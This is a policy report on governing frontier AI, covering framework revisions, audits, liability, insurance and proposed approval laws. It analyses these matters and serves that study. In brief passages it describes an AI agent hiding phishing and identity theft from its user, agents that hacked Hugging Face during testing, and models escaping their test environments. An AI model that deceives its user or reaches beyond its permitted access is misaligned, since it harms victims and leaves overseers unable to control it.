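California and the EU both let developers revise their frameworks so that the frameworks can keep up with the technology, but developers could also use revisions to quietly weaken their commitments. To measure this, Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or how firmly it bound the developer, then checked whether a reader could learn of the change from the developer's own account of the revision.

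In the eight revisions that came with an account of what had changed, the developers did not specifically identify 252 of 392 material changes, or 64%. This includes changes they mentioned only in general terms, for instance by announcing that safeguards had become less prescriptive. If those count as disclosed, the figure falls to 30%. xAI published no account for any of its four revisions.

When developers altered an existing commitment, they weakened, removed or relocated it 75% of the time. They failed to identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. The 75% figure excludes the 173 new commitments that developers added. With those included, commitments being weakened, removed or relocated account for just under half of all material changes.

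A change in a threshold's wording can make it harder to audit. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research used to give a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of a substantial acceleration. The revised version dropped the example and referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". An auditor could have tested a model against a doubling but would struggle to say when the new threshold had been crossed.

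SB 53's justification duty has not obviously helped. The strict figure was 60% for the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards, though Zhu accepts that these are far too few revisions to show that the law failed. The most likely reason for the lack of improvement is that a justification explains why a framework changed without listing what changed. The EU code requires a changelog describing how and why the framework changed, but a few general sentences can satisfy that too. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. Anthropic already comes closest to this. It has published a marked-up copy for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, in which it left 58 of 86 material changes unidentified.

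These figures depend on judgement. Claude models did much of the coding, no second person coded the changes independently, and the coders often disagreed about whether a vague mention counted as disclosure. When two other Claude models coded a sample, their strict figures were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58% for the same items. The broad finding still holds, but I would not rely much on the difference between 60% and 67%.

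The first alleged breach of SB 53 depended on the wording of OpenAI's framework. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of skipping the safeguards against deception and sabotage that its framework required at that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. It said the model had not shown this ability, but conceded that it had no definitive test and relied on proxies. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

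OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and chose the tests that decided whether it applied. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such provision for frameworks, so a vague commitment is safer for a developer than a precise one. However, the Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published both its framework and its safety report. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, thought the law required very little, "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

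### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An audit should catch what outsiders cannot see, but companies usually hire and pay their own auditors. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to submit yearly pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial on 473 plants, run with the state's regulator. Control plants kept choosing and paying their auditors. For treatment plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent engineers to repeat some of the readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

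Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment rather than the central fee or the repeat readings. It also had advantages that AI auditing lacks. The government had set the pollution limits, an engineer could measure a chimney's emissions twice, and the regulator could close a plant. But an AI auditor who depends on a developer for next year's contract is probably under no less pressure than a Gujarati one. Illinois lets companies pick their own auditors, the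 arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The state could adopt repeat checks fairly cheaply by having a second evaluator rerun a sample of the first one's tests. Random assignment would be harder, since few organisations can yet evaluate a frontier model.

New York City's experience suggests that many companies may never publish an audit. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen candidates must commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may have been exempt, because the law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do, so an outsider cannot tell an exempt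 employer from one that is ignoring the law.

The city's enforcement did little to settle the matter. In a December 2025 audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible department relied on complaints and had received two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

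Employers may also have had good reason not to publish audits, since an audit that shows bias could help a rejected applicant sue. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) similarly argues that a developer may rationally accept the penalty for not disclosing its training data if disclosure would expose it to larger claims under copyright or privacy law. Companies can exempt themselves less easily from SB 53 than from Local Law 144, because SB 53's thresholds are numerical and only a few well-known companies meet them. But its penalties are low, so those companies may still prefer paying them to disclosing.

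### How much an audit can establish

When an auditor signs a report, the public may not know whether the auditor inspected the company's systems or only read its documents. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this difference clear. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. They recommend this level as a baseline for frontier AI generally. At the second level, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's claims and examines risks across the whole company, including internal deployment. They want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon.

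The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. An auditor at the third level would take even fewer of the company's claims for granted, and one at the fourth could rule out any deception large enough to matter. So no auditor can currently promise to catch a frontier developer that is determined to mislead, although an audit would be most valuable in that case.

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues would also require them to disclose financial ties, observe cooling-off periods before moving between auditing and industry, and work on standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor. Another body would accredit auditors and could revoke their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises American financial auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors but do not require any particular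 one. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from mandatory audits, though they are also among the few people who have done this work. They argue that audit findings should lapse when the facts behind them change, since a developer may change its model within days. This applies to any yearly audit, including Illinois's, which could leave a clean report in circulation long after the model it describes is no longer in use.

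### The White House accord

The first outside audits under a government scheme may come from a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The accord describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

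The accord originally had no deadlines. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, and that the White House published them on 3 December. By the end of 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

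These dates put auditors in place a year before Illinois requires them, which is a gain if the auditors get proper access. But the accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline and no date by which an auditor must finish. A company could hire a firm on 31 December, give it a narrow brief and still keep its word. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The order of the deadlines is also odd, since the auditor is due a month before the standards that the auditor will presumably check.

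### Marking one's own homework

The main objection to this whole approach is that even a perfect audit of a weak framework would show only that the company had done the little it promised. The objection also applies to the laws. CSIS found that the stricter state bills failed while the ones that mirrored industry practice passed, and Anthropic published its own model framework while legislators were debating the bills.

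The usual defence of disclosure laws is that governments do not yet know enough to write better rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, called its approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 by arguing that acting early could entrench bad rules and waiting could leave people exposed, so the law has developers disclose evidence that later rules can use. The report presents SB 53 as a first step and says that California will need stronger evaluation and fuller incident reporting. AEI's comparison of the three state laws likewise calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

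This has some merit, because without published frameworks Zhu could not have counted the changes and the Midas Project could not have accused anyone. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators can use their written reports if a safety claim later proves false. It also concedes that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if nobody outside can check. California's SB 53 does little about that, because it requires no audit and creates no power to inspect a model.

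Governments could also give auditors a standard to check against other than the company's own rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers on 65 criteria drawn partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance, which shows that an outside benchmark is at least possible. A legislature could require developers to meet some of these criteria or explain publicly why they do not. Practices from older industries may suit AI badly. The evidence collected under SB 53 is supposed to help judge whether they do, but much of it will not be public. The Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly summaries of incidents from January 2027, but these will be anonymised and aggregated, so outside researchers will not be able to match an incident to the framework that failed to prevent it.

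## How does liability change what developers do?

Someone injured by a frontier model can sue its developer, even if the developer has fully complied with SB 53. The claim would normally fall under tort law, which differs somewhat between US states. This requires no new legislation. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that everyone, including AI developers, already has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. How much this affects developers' behaviour depends partly on how often victims could win, which depends on what they have to prove.

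### What a victim has to prove

In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) describes a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent works out that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal strangers' identities, and it hides this so well that the user never finds out. Suppose a victim loses $30,000 and sues the developer for negligence. She must show that the developer owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her loss, and that the law compensates losses of that kind.

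She may fail at the first step, because the general duty covers physical injury and property damage but covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If a human employee had defrauded her, she could sue that person for fraud, but she cannot sue a model. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the "remedial black-hole problem".

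If a court accepts that the developer owed a duty of care, the plaintiff usually has to name a precaution the developer should have taken but didn't. Courts treat breaking a safety statute or departing from common industry practice as strong evidence of carelessness, so the frameworks that developers now publish may help her. But courts examine a fairly narrow set of choices. Weil notes that when an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, rather than whether the trip was worth the risk or the driver could have used a lighter car. He expects them to ask whether an AI developer used established safety techniques, not whether it should have built such a model at all. A developer that used every established technique could therefore owe the plaintiff nothing, even if those techniques work badly.

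Causation is hard to prove for more practical reasons. Someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose AI it was. If they do find out, the developer can argue that the agent would have done the same thing even with the precaution that the developer failed to take.

### When a user or a modified copy does the harm

Nobody wanted the theft in that example. If a criminal had asked for it, the developer would argue that the criminal caused the harm. American courts increasingly accept this argument only when the developer could not have foreseen the misuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this helps victims, because AI companies themselves warn about misuse. But courts can interpret foreseeability differently. Some have protected gun manufacturers from suits over misuse that anyone could have foreseen, so states may well disagree about AI too.

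A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

When someone modifies an open-weight model, the original developer is a step further from any harm that results. Ball notes that people who hold a model's weights can often remove its safeguards with very little computing power. One person might do that and another might use the result for fraud. To win a case against the original developer, the victim would have to persuade a court that publishing the weights was careless, which is close to the kind of broad question that courts tend to avoid. The same problem can arise with ordinary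 businesses. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model, such as Meta's Llama, and the chatbot gives out false health information. The local company is fairly clearly responsible, but the law is unsettled on whether the American developer is too, and a patient would have to sue it across a border.

### Strict liability or a better kind of negligence

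Under strict liability, the victim has to show that the developer's activity caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. American courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Frontier AI development might qualify, since few companies do it and the risks could be unusually large. However, courts seldom add new activities to this category, and they typically refuse to apply the rule to a dangerous object once the maker has sold it. Victims could also sue under product liability, which is strict in some respects, but courts have not settled whether software is a product.

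Weil wants strict liability for AI. A developer that pays for all the harm it does has a reason to take every precaution that saves more than it costs, including precautions no regulator has thought of, and it still has that reason once the model is on sale. He adds that liability works even when people disagree about the size of the risk. This seems only half right, because legislators need not agree on the risk, but the developer still acts on its own estimate. Guerreiro and colleagues showed that liability has little effect on a developer that is too optimistic.

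Ramakrishnan offers a qualified defence of negligence. One of his objections to strict liability is that the developer pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit. In an invented example, a model that finds software flaws would be worth $500 million to society and would help criminals do $100 million of damage, while earning its developer $60 million. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $40 million by releasing the model, so it would withhold it, and society would lose a net gain of $400 million. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care could release the model without having to pay for the damage.

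He would change negligence law in two ways. Courts would recognise a duty to take care against releasing agents that do things which would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. And when a model has plainly malfunctioned, a jury could infer carelessness from that fact alone, which would spare the victim the cost of finding expert evidence. This comes fairly close to Rhode Island's SB 358, a bill that Weil helped design, although under negligence a careful developer could still win. (The SAFE AI Act's discussion draft would also make developers liable for some unintended acts of their models.)

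The table shows how the woman who lost $30,000 would fare. She has to prove causation under every rule.

| Rule | What else she must prove | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | The developer owed her a duty and failed to take reasonable care | Usually leaves out purely financial loss |
| Ramakrishnan's version | The agent did something that would be a crime or intentional tort in a person; the jury may infer carelessness | Courts have yet to adopt it |
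| Product liability | The model is a product and was defective | Misses internal deployment, stolen weights and many open-weight releases |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | Frontier development counts as abnormally dangerous | Courts rarely extend the list, and it concerns risks of physical harm |
| Rhode Island's SB 358 | The act would be a tort if a human did it, and neither the user nor anyone who modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it | Leaves out deliberate misuse |

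Ramakrishnan finds it most disturbing that liability discourages developers from looking for dangers and from telling anyone what they find, because looking creates records that a plaintiff can later show to a jury. Changing the liability rule would not fix this. Society relies on developers to find these dangers because hardly anyone else can. He concludes that government bodies or independent experts must check that developers investigate properly.

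He had reached a similar view two years earlier with van der Merwe and colleagues, who argued that tort law should support regulation, not replace it. Lawsuits give a developer a second reason to obey a safety rule, and a court can require more care than the rule does. Judges spread across fifty states are also harder for an industry to capture than one agency. But a claim can take years or decades, and most claims settle before a court rules, so developers may wait a long time to learn what the law requires. If forced to choose between the two, he and his colleagues would probably choose regulation.

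### Charging for near misses

Neither negligence nor strict liability gives a developer much reason to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt it, for the reasons Shavell gave. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil proposes that courts charge developers for this risk whenever a smaller accident reveals it, since no court could collect after the catastrophe itself. They would do so by awarding punitive damages on top of the victim's compensation.

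Suppose that a model escapes from its test environment and does $10 million of harm before engineers stop it. The evidence shows that an accident like this had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming an uninsurable loss of $1 trillion. The expected loss is

1/1,000 × $1 trillion = $1 billion.

The court would award $10 million in compensation plus $1 billion in added damages. If a thousand such accidents happened for every catastrophe, developers would pay $1 trillion in added damages, which is what the catastrophe would cost.

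A court would have several reasons to refuse. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* concedes that both changes are a lot to ask of judges and that legislation is the more likely route. The US Constitution also limits punitive damages, and a legislature cannot override that limit by passing a law. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards far above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would satisfy due process, and here the multiple is 100.

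The sum also depends heavily on the estimated 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. If the developer's expert persuades the jury that the chance was 1 in 100,000, the extra damages fall from $1 billion to $10 million. There is no record of past catastrophes to show which estimate is right. Weil accepts that his scheme would do little about disasters that come without warning. He also accepts that a developer might learn to prevent small accidents without making a large one less likely, so he would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the small accident would also reduce the larger risk.

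### Protection in return for oversight

Ball proposes a liability shield for privately certified developers. It would cover only tort claims over users' misuse, so developers could still be sued under civil rights and consumer protection law. To earn the shield, a developer would have to meet a heightened standard of care. Several private certifiers would compete on cost and methods, with safeguards against a race to the bottom.

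The shield helps developers most where courts would hold them responsible for misuse. In a state that treats AI companies as some states treat gun makers, a developer already has most of the protection and little reason to join. The shield would not help a developer in the identity theft case, because the user did nothing wrong. Van der Merwe and colleagues are wary of immunity in general. They accept that a legislature may protect developers who comply with regulation from lawsuits, but think it should be careful before doing so.

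### When insurers set the conditions

Insurance can turn a developer's general duty to pay for harm into detailed rules about daily conduct. Premiums are due every year, so they can influence a developer more directly than the distant and uncertain prospect of a lawsuit. Suppose an insurer charges a developer $100 million a year for liability cover and offers to halve the price if outside engineers can test the developer's containment systems. The developer would save $50 million a year by letting them in. Insurers can also monitor a client, refuse cover, make the client pay part of each loss, or reject a claim if the client broke the policy's terms.

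However, insurance also creates moral hazard, which is the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurers reduce harm despite this only under two conditions. First, something must already be pushing companies to take too little care, such as limited assets, a race for market share or overconfident founders. He finds all three in frontier AI. Second, the insurer must do enough to outweigh the moral hazard, and often it doesn't. Insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, treated safety as a box-ticking exercise, and encouraged clients to hide information that could be used against them in court.

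Insurance does least to reduce small product risks, because unhappy customers already punish the seller. It could help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders, but ordinary policies typically exclude those. Trout therefore favours a narrow mandate that makes the major developers buy catastrophic cover from one specialised insurer, preferably a mutual owned by its policyholders. A single insurer has no rivals to undercut on price, and the members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, so each has some reason to watch the rest. He would bar pure captives, insurers owned by the company they insure, because the loss would stay in the same corporate group. Trout works for an AI insurance company that could gain from a mandate, although it did not fund the research.

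*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* also suggests compulsory insurance, with more cover required for models with more dangerous capabilities. Liability law would then let private insurers decide whether a model may be released, because a developer that no insurer would cover could not train or deploy its model.

### Does the threat of a lawsuit make people more careful?

The best evidence comes from medicine. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, studied five states that between 2003 and 2005 capped malpractice damages for harms such as pain and suffering. They compared rates of adverse events in those states' hospitals with rates in states that made no such change. Patient safety gradually got worse in the states with new caps, which suggests that fear of lawsuits had been preventing some injuries.

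*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) uses American military law to study how immunity from malpractice suits affects care. Active-duty personnel cannot sue over negligent treatment in a military hospital, but their families can, and so can anyone treated in a civilian one. Some base hospitals also closed, which moved patients between the two systems for reasons unrelated to their health. Immunity lowered spending on inpatient care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

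Both findings could be true. The threat of a lawsuit may make hospitals more careful about avoidable errors and also make doctors order tests that protect only the doctor. An AI developer might respond in the same way, both fixing real faults and adding warnings and refusals that look good in court. The comparison is weakest for catastrophes because, unlike catastrophes, malpractice claims are common enough for hospitals to learn from and usually small enough for them to pay.

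Critics of liability often say that it discourages innovation. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, show with a simple model why the effect can go either way. The chance that a company develops a new technology is

x = (b_new − b_old) + (r_old − r_new)H,

where b is the expected profit from each technology, r is its chance of injuring someone and H is the expected cost of an injury to the company. Suppose the new technology adds 0.3 to profit and cuts the chance of injury from 20% to 10%. Doubling H from 1 to 2 raises the chance of development from 40% to 50%. If the new technology instead raises the chance of injury to 30%, doubling H lowers the chance of development from 20% to 10%. Liability therefore pushes companies towards safer inventions and away from riskier ones.

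Galasso and Luo's evidence fits this reasonably well. Using data from 1985 to 2005, they found that medical-device patenting fell by 15% when states capped malpractice damages, probably because doctors who feared lawsuits less wanted fewer devices that reduce risk. The most valuable patents were unaffected. They also cite a study by Viscusi and Moore of large US manufacturers in the early 1980s, which found that research spending rose with expected liability costs until those costs became very high.

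A study of medical implants shows the damage liability can do. When Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 under a mass of lawsuits, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material. DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars from these implants. It won every case, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Many suppliers left the market, and implant patents fell substantially over the next five years compared with patents for other medical devices. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that had no part in designing, making or selling the implants.

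A company that supplies a model for other firms' products could be in DuPont's position, though it would usually have far more revenue at stake and far more control over how the model behaves.

### AI cases in court

The first major ruling came in a case brought by Megan Garcia, whose teenage son died by suicide after long involvement with a Character.AI chatbot. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She also said she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech, a ruling that the free-speech group FIRE criticises in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. According to Futurism, she dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let the product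 liability claims go ahead, including those against Google. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* explains that one issue was whether Google could be liable as the maker of a component.

Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this case and four others in January 2026, so no court decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* noted that courts had not adopted any general theory of what duty an AI company has or what makes a chatbot defective.

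Several later rulings were procedural. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT contributed to a man's killing of his mother and himself, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. The same month, a woman said that her ex-boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her. Within days of her claim, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep blocking his account, which it had already suspended, and to hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

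Companies have changed their products without waiting for a verdict. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. The company introduced parental controls for ChatGPT a month later. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats that November. Regulators and journalists were pressing both companies at the time, so it is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed.

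States have since joined in, starting with Florida, which sued OpenAI in June 2026 and wants to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). Eight more states announced suits on 14 October. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). That may be easier to prove than the cause of a particular death, because it depends largely on what the company said and knew. The complaints draw on whistleblowers' warnings and on OpenAI's own admissions about an incident in which its agents hacked the AI repository Hugging Face during testing. A lawyer reading them might well advise a developer to write less down, as Ramakrishnan fears. Iowa has added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which could extend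 liability to what a developer does before release.

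## How would an approval regime decide whether a model may be released?

Most of the lawsuits over chatbots followed an injury or a death. An approval regime instead requires a decision before the model is released. Such regimes can vary greatly in strength, depending largely on who tests the model, who has to prove what, and what happens when the authority misses its deadline.

### From application to withdrawal

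A developer first has to find out whether the regime covers its model. Legislators usually set a compute threshold for this, but they also have to decide when an altered model counts as a new one. Requiring fresh approval for every update would soon give the authority more applications than it could read, while exempting all updates would let a developer win approval for a modest model and then make it far more capable. An approval law could use California's wording and cover "substantially modified" models, but somebody would still have to judge which modifications are substantial, and leaving that to the developer would weaken the regime.

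The developer then submits its evaluation results, its security arrangements and perhaps a safety case, which is a structured argument that a model is acceptably safe for a particular use. In the strictest version, the developer must show that the model is safe enough, so a gap in the evidence counts against the developer. In a milder version, reviewers examine the developer's plans. Under the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers would have judged whether a developer's framework, "when followed properly", was adequate for reducing catastrophic risk, according to King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the Act. In the weakest version, the government must prove that the model is dangerous, so a gap in the evidence helps the developer.

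Somebody also has to test the model, or at least check the developer's own tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, notes that there are only about five frontier labs, so government testers might be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. The Washington Examiner piece in favour of private verifiers argues that the government can't just run the tests because "the tests don't exist yet". Competing firms may well invent good tests sooner than an agency would, but until someone does, private verifiers can't run them either, which weakens the case for making verification compulsory now.

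Once it has the results, the authority approves the model, refuses it or sets conditions, such as limiting access to vetted users for three months. The limited trial release that Guerreiro and colleagues modelled would be a condition of this kind.

The law also has to specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline. OpenAI's blueprint would require testing before release, but the tests could not block a model, and the developer could release it once a deadline had passed. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that such a requirement would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". For example, suppose five developers each submit four models a year and the agency can review sixteen. If a missed deadline counts as approval, four models a year are released without review, and developers may learn to apply when the agency is busiest. If it counts as refusal, the backlog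 grows by four models a year and reaches eight after two years, which is six months' work. The law can reduce both problems by letting the agency pause the deadline while it waits for a developer's answers, although an agency could abuse this to stall.

Evaluation should continue after deployment, as ARI wants, because people find new uses for a model once it is released. If new evidence shows that the model is too dangerous, the authority can withdraw permission. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can then switch it off, but withdrawal achieves little for an open-weight model because other people may already have copies. Hospitals and businesses may also depend on the model by then, so officials would probably hesitate more to withdraw permission than to refuse it before release.

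### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Supporters of licensing often ask for an "FDA for AI". In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, define approval regulation as a government licence that depends at least partly on the applicant completing a required minimum of experiments. They argue that simply copying this kind of regulation from drugs would suit frontier AI badly.

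One difficulty is defining the product. A drug application covers a particular compound at a stated dose for a stated illness, and patients take the same compound that the company tested. But an AI developer may offer one set of weights as a chatbot, a coding agent and a component in other companies' software. The authority would learn fairly little from chatbot tests about an agent with access to a company's network, and nobody could test every combination of model, tools and instructions.

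Approval also assumes that someone can measure the risk. In a drug trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and not to others, then count who falls ill. Carpenter and Ezell think that AI harms involve Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can attach reliable probabilities to the outcomes. Researchers cannot count disasters that have never happened. The risks may also spread to people who never used the model, such as the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack, whereas a drug's side effects fall mainly on the patient, who has agreed to take it. Testing a model can also be dangerous, as developers learned in 2026 when models reached beyond their test environments.

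Finally, an authority has to know which firms it should be regulating. A drug company has to come forward because it can hardly sell an unapproved medicine through pharmacies. AI development involves more parties. One company trains a model, a second fine-tunes it, a third builds a product on it, and a user connects that product to a bank account. Any of them could create the danger, and the authority may not know about some of them. A developer that uses its model only internally never has to bring it to market. This worry seems overstated for the largest training runs, since few companies can afford them and their data centres are hard to hide. It is much more serious for people who modify open-weight models.

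Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. They expect governments to learn from lighter rules and better testing methods, which could make approval workable later. Most of the problems they describe affect conduct rules too, since a court or an auditor also needs to know what the product is and how risky it is. The problems are worse for an approval authority because it has to answer those questions before anyone may use the model.

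### Four proposals from late 2026

Members of Congress began proposing legislation before those methods were ready. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026, followed by a discussion draft. Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, and Representative Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim and colleagues compared the three congressional proposals, and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) examined the company's draft.

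| Proposal | Who tests | What can stop a release | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | The lack of an approval, which every advanced model needs | Survive |
| SAFE AI Act draft (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Failure to meet government safety standards, or a block by the Commerce Secretary | Survive |
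| Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | A government block, but with no binding federal safety standards behind it | Survive |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators that certify themselves and register with the Commerce Department | A federal court order, for an imminent risk of catastrophe | Overridden for frontier AI, in wording that Anthropic has promised to revise |

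Only MONITOR is a full licensing regime, yet Hashim and colleagues judge SAFE to be the strongest of the three congressional proposals. Their judgment is defensible, because a licence is only as useful as the test behind it, and a developer that could choose among private verifiers might get approved too easily. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors within the AI companies", which is closer to what SAFE proposes. SAFE also covers internal deployment and goes well beyond release decisions, because CAISI could make developers set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow.

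SAFE's main weakness is its timetable. Most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment, so they would not begin until July 2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes this as a targeted power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". If the final text keeps to that description, SAFE would serve mainly as an emergency power for its first 18 months and become something like an approval regime only after that.

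FRONTIER has changed a good deal since the summer. Under the June draft, a government lawyer had to ask a court to block a model. The July version, since superseded, gave the Commerce Secretary an emergency power to suspend one, and *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The July version would have overridden state frontier laws such as SB 53, as would a Senate draft that Stan described in September. Trahan's revision would leave stronger state laws in place, but it has lost its Republican co-author, Representative Obernolte, at least for now.

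Anthropic's draft bill is a conduct rule that also gives the government a very narrow power to block models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of exceeding the harm thresholds in the July version of FRONTIER (50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

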